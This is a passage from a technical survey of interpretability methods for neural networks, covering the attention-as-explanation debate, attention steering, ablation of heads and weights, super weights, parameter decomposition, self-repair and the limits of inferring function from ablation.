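The original weights were better than equal weights on all four tasks, and much better than the adversary's weights on every task except Anemia, perhaps because the adversary's attention stayed closer to the original there. So the original attention contains information about which words matter.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that a network can make the same predictions with different attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that this is a problem for anyone who wants the one true account of how a network reached its answer. Their tests support the weaker claim that trained attention weights tend to be higher on useful words. This does not justify reading a heatmap as the reason for a particular prediction.

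The first objection also applies to NLIZE, because a slider can set weights that the attention stage would never produce. Such an edit still shows how the classifier responds to a given alignment, but not how the network would behave if it had learned to align words that way.

Later work left the question open. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that training an adversary to copy the original network's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes it towards similar attention. It adds that a large difference in attention could mean the adversary has found another valid explanation. The kind of task also seems to matter. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that attention weights were essential to explaining models that compare two texts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022)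 could not train adversaries to produce different attention for question answering or natural language inference. This is mildly encouraging for NLIZE, which works on natural language inference, though a failed search doesn't prove that no alternative exists.

### Suppressing and emphasising words

The networks in the 2019 dispute had one or two attention layers. A transformer can have hundreds of attention heads, each with its own weights, so it has no single heatmap to evaluate. Several later methods use attention mainly as a convenient place to intervene.

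Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *AtMan*, reduce the attention to one token in every layer and head and measure how much less probable a chosen output becomes. They edit the raw attention scores, before softmax turns them into shares:

new raw score = (1 − f) × old raw score

They set f to 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the raw score. A negative f amplifies the token instead of suppressing it. In one example, the chosen continuation of "Ben likes to eat burgers and" is "fries". Suppressing each token in turn identified "burgers" as the most influential. The same edits can steer what the model writes. When a prompt mentioned both soccer and math, suppressing or amplifying one of those words changed the topic of the continuation.

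Multiplying a raw score by 0.1 moves it towards 0, which lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. A token with a negative raw score can therefore gain attention when the method is supposed to suppress it.

Suppressing one token at a time, like removing one passage at a time, can miss information that appears more than once. An object in an image often covers many patches, so AtMan can also suppress similar tokens together.

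Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on questions about short passages in which people had marked each answer. Its average precision in finding the marked words was 73.7%, compared with 72.7% for the best gradient method. Its main practical advantage was that it needed little more memory than an ordinary run, whereas the gradient method needed more than twice as much. The benchmark measures agreement with human labels, so it doesn't directly test whether the model used the marked words.

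AtMan calculates its scores from the effects of edits and doesn't assume that a large attention weight means a large influence, so it has little bearing on the old dispute over that assumption.

In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) use attention edits to control a model. Their method, PASTA, lets the user mark part of a prompt for emphasis, such as the final instruction. At selected heads, the software multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked tokens by 0.01 and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. In the toy classifier, marking "good" would raise its attention weight from 0.4 to 0.985 and the score from −2 to 9.7.

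The choice of heads is crucial. Zhang and colleagues steered each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks and kept the heads that ranked near the top on all four. They recommend steering about 50 to 150 heads. On a task that required answers in a strict data format, LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, did worse with every head steered than with none, probably because it lost too much of the other information in the prompt.

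| Method, LLaMA-7B | Average score over four tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 67.3 |
| Asterisks around the marked text | 49.4 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 73.5 |
| PASTA, heads chosen without the test task | 85.9 |
| PASTA, heads chosen with the test task | 95.5 |

The fairest comparison for a new task is between 73.5 and 85.9, because the highest score required labelled examples of the task itself. LLaMA-7B also had not been specifically trained to follow instructions, so current models would probably gain less from the same edit.

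PASTA shows that changing attention at the right heads can strongly affect what a model writes. This is evidence against the claim that attention makes no difference to the output, which is a careless reading of Jain and Wallace. It doesn't show that a model's unedited attention explains its answers, because Zhang and colleagues found the useful heads by testing edits rather than by reading attention weights.

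### Blocking attention between reasoning sentences

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and each step can depend on many earlier ones. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that most influence the rest. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

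One method blocks all attention to a single sentence, in every layer and head, while leaving the text unchanged. It then measures how much the model's predictions change for each token in the later sentences. Averaging these changes over the tokens of a later sentence gives the blocked sentence's direct effect on it.

Bogdan and colleagues point out that attention weights themselves don't measure causation, which is why they intervened. They also recognise that blocking a whole sentence could put the model in an unnatural state, so they checked the results against a method that doesn't edit the model's internals. For each sentence, they had the model write the rest of the solution 100 times from that point, then compared continuations that kept the sentence with those in which the model wrote something different in its place.

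The two methods agreed only loosely. Their rank correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions and averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial because the methods measure partly different things and rewriting adds random noise. If an early result affects the answer through a later sentence that repeats it, rewriting can capture the whole effect, while blocking captures only the direct part. A correlation of 0.20 is still too low to justify relying on blocking alone for any particular pair of sentences.

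They also tried reading the attention weights without editing them. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, often ones that state a plan or reconsider an earlier step. The attention a sentence received from these heads had an average correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the rewriting experiment. So attention is a weak indicator of influence in a modern reasoning model too. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) nevertheless uses this attention to identify influential reasoning sentences.

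### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, come closest to the original question, because they test whether attention weights can predict what happens when part of the input is removed. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head h a learned coefficient θ_h. The predicted influence of a passage s is

influence(s) = θ_1 × attention_1(s) + θ_2 × attention_2(s) + …

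where attention_h(s) is the attention that head h pays to the passage while the model writes the response, averaged over the tokens of the response.

AT2 learns its coefficients from 2,000 examples. For each example, it removes random parts of the input 32 times and records how probable the original response remains. This takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model. AT2 can then score the passages in a new input in less than half the time of a single run. ContextCite, which fits a new linear model for every response, needs at least 32 runs each time.

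One example shows why heads need different coefficients. A model correctly identified the length of a kicker's shortest field goal from a report of an American football game. One head attended most to the lengths of his three field goals, while two others attended mostly to apparently unrelated words. Averaging all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

The same pattern appeared in larger tests. Plain averages of attention predicted the effects of removal quite well for some models but poorly for Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model. AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate model to many removals, even for Phi-3.5-Mini. It worked almost as well when its coefficients came from a general set of instructions as when they came from the task being tested. On questions that required combining two passages among many irrelevant ones, keeping only the passages with the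 highest AT2 scores improved the answers.

AT2 supports both sides of the 2019 dispute. Attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of many removals, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's results suggested they might. But a user can't get that information from a heatmap alone, because only experiments show which heads to trust. A large coefficient also doesn't prove that the model uses a head to produce its answer, since the head might merely attend to the same passages that other heads use.

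## Ablating components and learned weights

Researchers use "ablation" to mean suppressing a component's internal state during a single run. They also use it to mean deleting or altering learned parameters, which affects every later run. In the toy classifier, setting the contribution of "not" to zero for the review "not good film" raises its score from −2 to 4. Setting the learned value of "not" to zero also gives 4, but it changes the score of every other review that contains "not".

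Ablating a whole component can be equivalent to changing its learned weights. An attention head's output passes through a learned matrix before it joins the rest of the network's state, so setting that matrix to zero is equivalent to zeroing the head's output on every input. Patching has no equivalent change to the weights, because the replacement value comes from another input and differs from run to run. A single run is enough to test whether one prediction depends on a state, but the effect of deleting a weight has to be measured over many inputs, because the same deletion can be harmless on one input and do serious damage on another.

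### Removing attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each attention head's output by a number that was normally 1, and set that number to 0 to remove the head. They tested an English-to-French translation model and BERT, an early Google language model. In the translation model's encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of the 96 heads, and in half of those cases the translations got better.

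That doesn't mean the other 88 heads could all be removed together. BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 36.05 for the full model to around 30 with only a fifth of the encoder's heads left. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole network, performance changed little until they had removed about 20% of the translation model's heads or 40% of BERT's, and then dropped sharply.

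In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) gave each encoder head in an English-to-Russian translation model a learned gate, then continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. Closing 38 of the 48 gates removed those heads and lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU points. The heads that remained longest tended to have recognizable functions, such as attending to the neighboring word or linking a verb to its subject.

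Michel and colleagues removed heads from a trained model, whereas Voita and colleagues let the rest of the encoder adapt as heads were removed. The experiment by Voita and colleagues shows that ten heads are enough once the model has adapted, but the original model may still have used the other 38.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why so many heads are dispensable. It analyses a simplified attention model in which a known number of hidden features matter. For two variants of softmax, the model needed roughly one head per feature, and the rest could be removed without much loss. In large language models, however, nobody knows the number of features, and a head's role can vary with the text. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites later work with learned gates as evidence that a head's effect depends on context.

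### Switching units on and off by hand

Some tools let people make these edits without programming. GAN Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues presented in 2018, works on networks that generate images. It finds units that are active where a certain kind of object, such as a tree, appears. Users can switch these units off or turn them up and see the new image. Switching off the tree units removes trees from a scene. Turning up the door units can add a door to a building but does little in the sky, so the effect of an edit depends on what surrounds it.

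OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, released in 2024, lets users switch off a neuron or attention head in a small language model. The user picks a prompt and two possible next tokens, and sees how the change affects the relative probability of the two tokens. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets users amplify or suppress features while a model generates text. Features are patterns in the model's internal states that researchers have extracted and labelled. In 2025 the site added graphs of how features influence one another on a given prompt, and users can test a graph by changing a feature and rerunning the model.

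All of these tools edit internal states. Interactive tools for learned weights are less developed, partly because a single weight rarely has a meaning that a label could convey.

### One run per component and the gradient shortcut

Removing components one at a time takes one run per component, which is 37,008 runs per prompt for the heads and neurons of GPT-2 Small. Testing every combination of its 144 heads alone would take 2¹⁴⁴ runs, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

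*Attribution patching* estimates all the single effects at once from slopes:

estimated change in output = (replacement value − current value) × slope of the output with respect to the component's value

If the component's value is a vector, the software does this for each entry and adds up the results. It runs the model once on the original input and once on the contrasting input to get the replacement values, then does one backward pass to get every slope. The amount of computation is about the same for ten components as for 37,000.

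Michel and colleagues used a version of this shortcut to decide which heads to remove first. They scored each head by the slope of the model's error with respect to the head's multiplier. Moving the multiplier from 1 to 0 replaces the head's output with zero, so this score is attribution patching with a replacement value of zero. They took the absolute value for each example before averaging, so that positive and negative effects would not cancel. Removing heads in this order gave better results than removing them in order of the measured effect of removing each head alone.

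The shortcut fails when the slope changes between the current value and the replacement. Suppose the output is the larger of two signals, 10 and 9.9. The slope is 1 for the first signal and 0 for the second, so the estimated effect of setting the first to zero is a drop of 10. The actual drop is 0.1, because the output then equals the second signal. It therefore makes sense to use slopes to shortlist components, then rerun the model to check them. The shortlist can still leave out an important component whose slope is zero at its current value.

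### Optimal Brain Damage

Learned weights pose a further problem for slope-based estimates. Training adjusts the weights until the average error on the training data stops falling, at which point the slope of that average with respect to each weight is close to zero. A slope-based estimate would then make every weight appear unimportant.

*Optimal Brain Damage*, a 1990 paper by Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla, uses curvature instead. If each weight w_i changes by δ_i, the change in the error E is approximately

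ΔE ≈ Σ g_i δ_i + ½ Σ h_ii δ_i² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} h_ij δ_i δ_j

Here g_i is the slope for weight i, h_ii is the curvature (how fast that slope changes as the weight moves), and h_ij measures how the effect of one weight depends on another. At the end of training, the slopes are about zero, so the first sum disappears. The method also assumes that the last sum is small enough to ignore. Deleting weight i means changing it by −w_i, which leaves

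ΔE_i ≈ ½ h_ii w_i²

The estimated damage from deleting a weight is half the curvature times the squared weight. A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 has an estimate of 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 has an estimate of 0.5. Deleting the smaller weight would do more damage, so removing the smallest weights first would start with the wrong one.

Ignoring the last sum makes the estimates inaccurate when weights serve the same function. Suppose the error is E = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and both weights equal 1, so E = 0. Both curvatures are 1, and the formula correctly predicts that deleting either weight raises the error to 0.5. The two estimates add up to 1, but deleting both weights raises the error to 2.

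### Single weights that ruin a model

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that deleting one particular weight from Llama-7B, which has about seven billion, left it unable to write sensible text. Its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.11% to 35.14%. Deleting the 7,000 largest other weights instead, some of them larger than this one, lowered accuracy only to 69.22%.

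For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues used both kinds of ablation to find out why. The weight is in an early layer, where it produces one extremely large activation that persists through all the later layers. They deleted the weight, then restored that activation during each run. Accuracy recovered to about 50%, regaining about 42% of what the deletion had removed. The large activation therefore explains part of the damage, and the rest must come from the weight's other effects, a distinction they couldn't have made by deleting the weight alone.

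Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models using the locations that Yu and colleagues published. How severe it appeared depended on the measure. In OLMo-7B, perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, went from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

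Subramanian and colleagues deleted weights that they had chosen by size in five other models, found no measurable effect, and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. That may be true, but Yu and colleagues had located their weights by looking for spikes in activations, and the weight they found in Llama-7B wasn't the largest. The null result is better evidence that size is a poor way to find such weights than that these five models have none.

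Large weights were also poor targets for training. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on the science questions, accuracy fell from 60.65% to 26.3%, roughly the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights instead, in the layers that contain most of the largest ones, raised accuracy from 60.65% to 64.18%.

A similar pattern may exist at a larger scale. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are crucial.

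### Splitting weights into removable parts

A single weight is often the wrong unit to remove. Suppose a layer receives two numbers and outputs their sum and their difference. It has four weights:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 1 | −1 |

Suppose a two-by-two weight matrix turns the inputs 3 and 3 into the outputs 6 and 0, and setting any one of its four weights to zero changes an output by 3. Removing weights one at a time then suggests that all four matter. But the whole bottom row could be set to zero, or shrunk by any factor, without changing the output for these inputs.

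*Parameter decomposition* searches for groups of this kind. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, splits a network's weights into components that satisfy three conditions.

The components add up to the original weights. Each is as simple as possible, and the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input. A component can span neurons, heads and layers. If a network stored the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, a single component should contain it, and removing that component should change only the outputs that use the fact. Braun and colleagues recovered the right components in toy networks whose workings they already knew. But each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the method relied on slopes to estimate which components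 mattered.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computation the method needs by using rank-one matrices as the parts. Each matrix responds to one pattern in its input and writes one pattern to the output, as in each row of the table above. For every part and every input, a small trained network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. The software multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and trains the whole to reproduce the original output, with a penalty on high values of g. A part can therefore have an importance of 0 only if removing it, fully or partly and together with any other unimportant parts, doesn't change the output.

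Random numbers rarely produce the most damaging combination, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added a search for it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 parts overall, but only 205 on average at any one position in a text. In the attention layers, the parts typically spanned several heads, which suggests that a head is often the wrong unit too. As a proof of concept, the researchers edited some of the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

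The decomposition is still quite lossy. With only the parts rated above zero, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A longer search also found more damaging combinations. The average KL divergence from the original's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but a divergence of 25 means that some parts rated unimportant matter in combination.

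### Matryoshka Attribution

*Matryoshka Attribution*, introduced earlier, learns how much of each component to patch. Every component has a score s, which starts at 0. At each training step, the software draws a random budget k, the number of components that may keep their own output. It then finds the constant c for which the shares

α = sigmoid(s + c)

add up to k. These shares are the proportions in the partial patches. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to preserve the original prediction. With three components, the shares might be:

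| Score | Share with a budget of 1 | Share with a budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

A larger budget raises all the shares without changing their order, so the best set of ten components always contains the best set of five. The method is named after Russian dolls because of this nesting. Earlier methods that learned such masks needed a separate training run for each set size.

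On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), the method scored 5.6 on the secret test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. These scores are for the version that ranks connections between components. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked connections, from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and patches the rest. It measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one remains at each size, then takes the area under the curve. Connections that exactly reproduced the model's preference at every size would score about 1.

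A score of 5.6 therefore means that the selected connections favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does, presumably because the patches removed connections that worked against it. This is impressive if the aim is to find what drives an answer, but the selected connections don't faithfully reproduce the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a second measure, which counts how often the right answer still comes out ahead and gives more weight to small sets. On that measure, their method was the best or close behind Integrated Gradients, depending on the kind of component.

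They also extended the method to weights that changed in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The replacement value for a weight is the value it had before fine-tuning:

new weight = old weight + α × (fine-tuned weight − old weight)

Arora and colleagues wanted to find which weight changes caused one behavior that fine-tuning had added. Another model scored whole answers for that behavior. These scores have no usable gradient, so they trained the ranking of weights by reinforcement learning. In a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, restoring 1% of the weights to their old values removed the behavior, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%. The model's score for following instructions fell from 74.7% to 71.7% when Matryoshka Attribution chose the 1%, and to 47.5% when a gradient method chose it.

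The result shows that restoring these weights is sufficient to remove the behavior, but the behavior may not be stored only in them, since restoring a different 1% might work as well.

### When removing either part changes nothing

Suppose a model's output is the larger of two signals, A and B, and both are 10. Removing either one leaves the output at 10, but removing both reduces it to 0. Removing one at a time therefore suggests that neither signal matters, although together they account for the whole output.

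Removing pairs solves this case, but if there were three equal signals, removing any two would still change nothing. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, so searching through larger groups soon becomes impractical.

In this example, neither signal changes when the other does. In language models, ablating one component can change what later layers compute, because they receive the altered state. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player is known for.

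They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer's output adds to the score of the predicted word, with all other layers held fixed. The *total effect* is the change in that score when the layer is ablated and the outputs of later layers are allowed to change in response. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on its output.

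When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading word also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where these responses were strongest, they made up for about 70% of the loss. One earlier explanation was dropout, which switches off units at random during training and so could teach a network to cope with missing parts. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect.

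*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same with single heads and ordinary text. It defines self-repair as a head's direct effect on the score of the correct next word, minus the drop in that score when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair sometimes exceeded the direct effect, so that ablating the head raised the score. Ablation results can't be corrected by a fixed percentage, because the amount of self-repair varied widely from word to word, even for the same head.

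Some of the repair comes from rescaling. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides its internal state by a number proportional to the state's size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so dividing by the smaller number makes everything that remains larger. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head makes the remaining scores 2% larger. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair. The effect also occurs for heads in the last layer, which have no later layers to compensate for them.

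More recent evidence suggests that some of the response is part of a model's normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The correction is stronger when the previous layer's contribution is larger. Ablating a layer should therefore weaken the correction that follows, which would hide some of the layer's direct effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern, yet researchers have found backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

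### Joint ablation and Shapley values

To account for backup components, a researcher can ablate one component, check which later components now have a larger direct effect, and then ablate those together with the first. If the output degrades sharply only when all of them are ablated, the first component mattered and the others compensated when it alone was removed.

*Shapley values*, the rule from game theory behind SHAP, take every combination of components into account. A component's Shapley value is the average drop in output when it is removed, taken over all possible orders of removing the components one by one. In the example with two equal signals, the signal removed first gets 0 and the other gets 10, so each has a Shapley value of 5. Zhang and colleagues list Neuron Shapley, from 2020, among the methods for components. Computing the values exactly is infeasible for a large network,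 but a sample of random orders gives an estimate. For GPT-2 Small's heads, 100 random orders would take about 14,400 runs.

The averaging discards information that joint ablation preserves. In each of the models below, the output is 10 before any removal:

| Output | Drop without A | Drop without B | Drop without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of two signals of 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
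| Sum of two signals of 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Smaller of two signals of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The Shapley values are the same whether either signal is enough on its own, each supplies half, or both are necessary. Someone who wants to disable an ability needs to know which case applies, and can find out by comparing the drops in performance from ablating each signal alone and both together.

Self-repair makes credit harder to assign. McGrath and colleagues describe a toy model in which a backup outputs nothing until the main component fails, then supplies the whole signal. The Shapley value of each is again half the output, although the backup contributed nothing in the intact run. Shapley values are reasonable for identifying which components could produce the output, but the direct effect is a better measure of how the model actually produced it, because it gives all the credit to the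 main component.

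## How data-level sensitivity differs from parameter-level ablation

Editing an input shows how a model treats a different case, while deleting a learned parameter changes the model itself, including how it treats cases the user never looked at. The reviews "not good film" and "not dull film" illustrate this in the toy classifier, where "dull" has a learned value of −2 and gets the same attention as "good".

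| Edit | Score of "not good film" | Score of "not dull film" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −10 |
| Delete "not" from the first review | 6.67 | −10 |
| Zero the contribution of "not" while the classifier processes the first review | 4 | −10 |
| Set the learned value of "not" to 0 | 4 | −4 |

Someone who tested only the first review couldn't tell the last two edits apart. On the second review, the two edits differ only in the score, because the prediction is "negative" either way.

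*Data-level sensitivity* is how a prediction changes in response to changes in the input variables, such as deleting "not". *Parameter-level ablation* removes a learned parameter, such as the value for "not".

| | Data-level sensitivity | Parameter-level ablation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | An input variable, such as a word or an income | One or more learned parameters |
| Inputs affected | The edited one | All inputs, until someone restores the parameter |
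| Graded or removal | Usually graded | Usually removal |
| Access needed | Permission to run the model | The weights themselves |
| Question | What would this model predict in a different case? | What can the model still do without this parameter? |

Data-level analysis tends to use graded edits and parameter-level ablation tends to use removals, but mostly by convention. A user can also delete a whole word from the input or change a learned value slightly, so a fair comparison of the two levels needs edits of the same kind. Editing an internal state falls between the two levels because it lasts for one run, like an input edit, but requires access to the network's internals, like a parameter edit.

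Editing a model's weights is risky because one edit can affect many outputs. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, present a program that lets users switch off a neuron during a run or rewrite a fact in a language model's weights. In one test, they edited the weights of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, to place China in Antarctica. The model's perplexity on a separate set of texts rose about fiftyfold, although two similar edits to other facts did no such damage. Rewording a prompt can't cause this damage because it leaves the weights unchanged.

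### When "data" means training data

The word "data" can also refer to the examples a model learned from. Tan's *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* uses "data sensitivity" for the effect of hiding parts of an input image, while Zhang and colleagues' comparison of attribution methods uses "data attribution" for the effect of training examples. The simplest data attribution method removes one example, retrains the model and compares the predictions. That takes one training run per example, so other methods estimate the effect from gradients and curvature. Researchers have applied such estimates to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

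Removing a training example changes the learned parameters, so it can affect the model's output on every later input. In this way it resembles a weight edit more than an input edit. For example, if the toy classifier had trained without one negative review containing "not", it would probably have learned a slightly less negative value for the word. The scores of all reviews containing "not" would then be slightly different.

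### Attention weights, embeddings and trained prompts

In unclear cases, it helps to ask whether the edit would still be in force for the next input.

An edit to an attention weight affects only the current text, because the network computes new attention weights for each text. But a user could also write a rule that halves the attention to "not" in every text. The classifier would then behave like a model with different parameters, even though the rule doesn't change any learned parameter.

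Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that for one common type of weight edit the equivalence is exact. Suppose a layer multiplies an internal state o by a learned matrix W. Adding the product of two vectors, b and a, to the matrix gives

(W + b aᵀ) o = W o + (a · o) b

The right-hand side is the original output plus the vector b times a number that depends on the state. Editing the weights in this way is the same as adding that scaled vector in every run. So an edit's level depends on whether it applies to one run or to all of them, not on its mathematical form.

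A word embedding is the vector that a network looks up for each token. The lookup table holds learned parameters, but the copy the network makes for a particular text is an internal state. Gathani and colleagues list embedding vectors among data values, which fits the copy but not the table. In the toy classifier, a word's learned value is a one-number embedding. Zeroing the contribution of "not" amounts to editing the copy, while setting its learned value to 0 edits the table.

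Trained prompt vectors are the hardest case to classify. In prompt tuning, training adjusts a few vectors that the software places in front of every text, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Removing these vectors is a parameter-level ablation, because they come from training and apply to every text. But the network processes them as it would process words, so someone who regards only the fixed network as the model could reasonably call them input.

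### One method or two kinds of evidence

Data-level sensitivity and parameter-level ablation arguably differ only in their target. In the grammar by Gathani and colleagues, the target is the only building block that changes between them, so one software interface can serve both.

Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to training examples, and to slopes and linear approximations as well as perturbations. Shapley values exist for inputs, training examples and components, and a method called COAR does for components what LIME does for inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the gaps in one field to find methods it could borrow from another, such as curvature for components. *Optimal Brain Damage* had already used curvature in 1990 to choose which weights to delete, so the fields may be even further apart than Zhang and colleagues suggest.

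A linear model provides further support. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, use the example

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The slope with respect to the input x₁ is the parameter w₁, and the slope with respect to w₁ is x₁. Setting either one to 0 removes the same product, w₁x₁, so both changes have the same effect on a single prediction of this model.

Removing a weight and zeroing an input have different effects when there is more than one prediction. Suppose a linear model gives feature x₁ a weight w₁ of 2, and x₁ is 3 in one example and −3 in another. Removing w₁ lowers the first output by 6 and raises the second by 6. Setting x₁ to 0 in the first example also lowers the first output by 6, but does not change the second.

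An input edit leaves the model unchanged, so its result describes the model people use. An ablation alters the model, so applying its result to the original requires an assumption about how the other parts behave when one is missing. Some parameters also don't correspond to any part of the input. For example, changing the toy classifier's multiplier from 5 to 0 gives every review a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5, which no edit to a single word could do.

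The first view is right about how to compute an effect, and the second is right about what someone may conclude from it. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept that the three kinds of attribution provide complementary information. For instance, input scores might not show that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, while an analysis of its components finds neurons that encode a biased pattern.

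### From a broken behavior to the part responsible

When removing a component C breaks a behavior B, it is tempting to conclude that C performs B. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Without C, the model no longer does B.
2. The loss of C caused this, and not the value that replaced it.
3. Without C, the model still does other things.
4. C carries out B itself, instead of supplying something that B depends on.

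The ablation establishes only the first premise. Researchers can test the second by trying other replacement values and the third by testing other behaviors. The fourth requires evidence of what C computes in the intact model. For example, without its multiplier of 5, the toy classifier can't distinguish good reviews from bad ones, but the multiplier contains no information about any word. (The reverse inference, that C plays no part in B because removing it changes nothing, fails when another component can take over.)

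Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this kind of reasoning on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles that engineers fully understand. In a simulation, they removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

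Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. If removing a transistor stops only *Donkey Kong*, a researcher might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor". The first three premises hold: the game fails, the simulation removes the transistor cleanly, and the other two games still run. The fourth is false because the transistor performs a small part of some basic operation, such as adding two numbers, which *Donkey Kong* happens to need and the other two games don't. Jonas and Kording also doubt that the pattern would extend to other games, so the third premise looks strong only because they tested so few.

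They acknowledge that starting a game is a poor test because it involves many operations at once. Removing transistors might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single calculation. They add that neuroscientists have the same problem, since it is very hard to find a behavior that requires only one brain function.

The analogy with neural networks is also limited. The processor receives each game as input, so there is no reason for any transistor to be specific to one game. A language model, however, stores facts in its weights, and some weights could well matter for one fact and little else. The study therefore proves that the inference can fail even when the experiment is flawless, but it doesn't measure how often the inference fails in trained networks.

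### Where a fact is and where an edit works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the component that performs a behavior is a good place to change that behavior, using 652 facts learned by GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of patching. In one example, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" lowered this to 0.001. They then restored the original internal states in a few adjacent layers and measured the recovery:

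tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) / (original probability − noisy probability)

A value of 1 means that those states were enough to restore the answer. The researchers then used an editing method called ROME to change the weights of one layer so that the model would give a false answer. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the maximum possible rise.

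At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. It was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

A ceiling effect may explain part of this. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But they got similar results with other editing methods and other measures, including whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. Even when they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variance.

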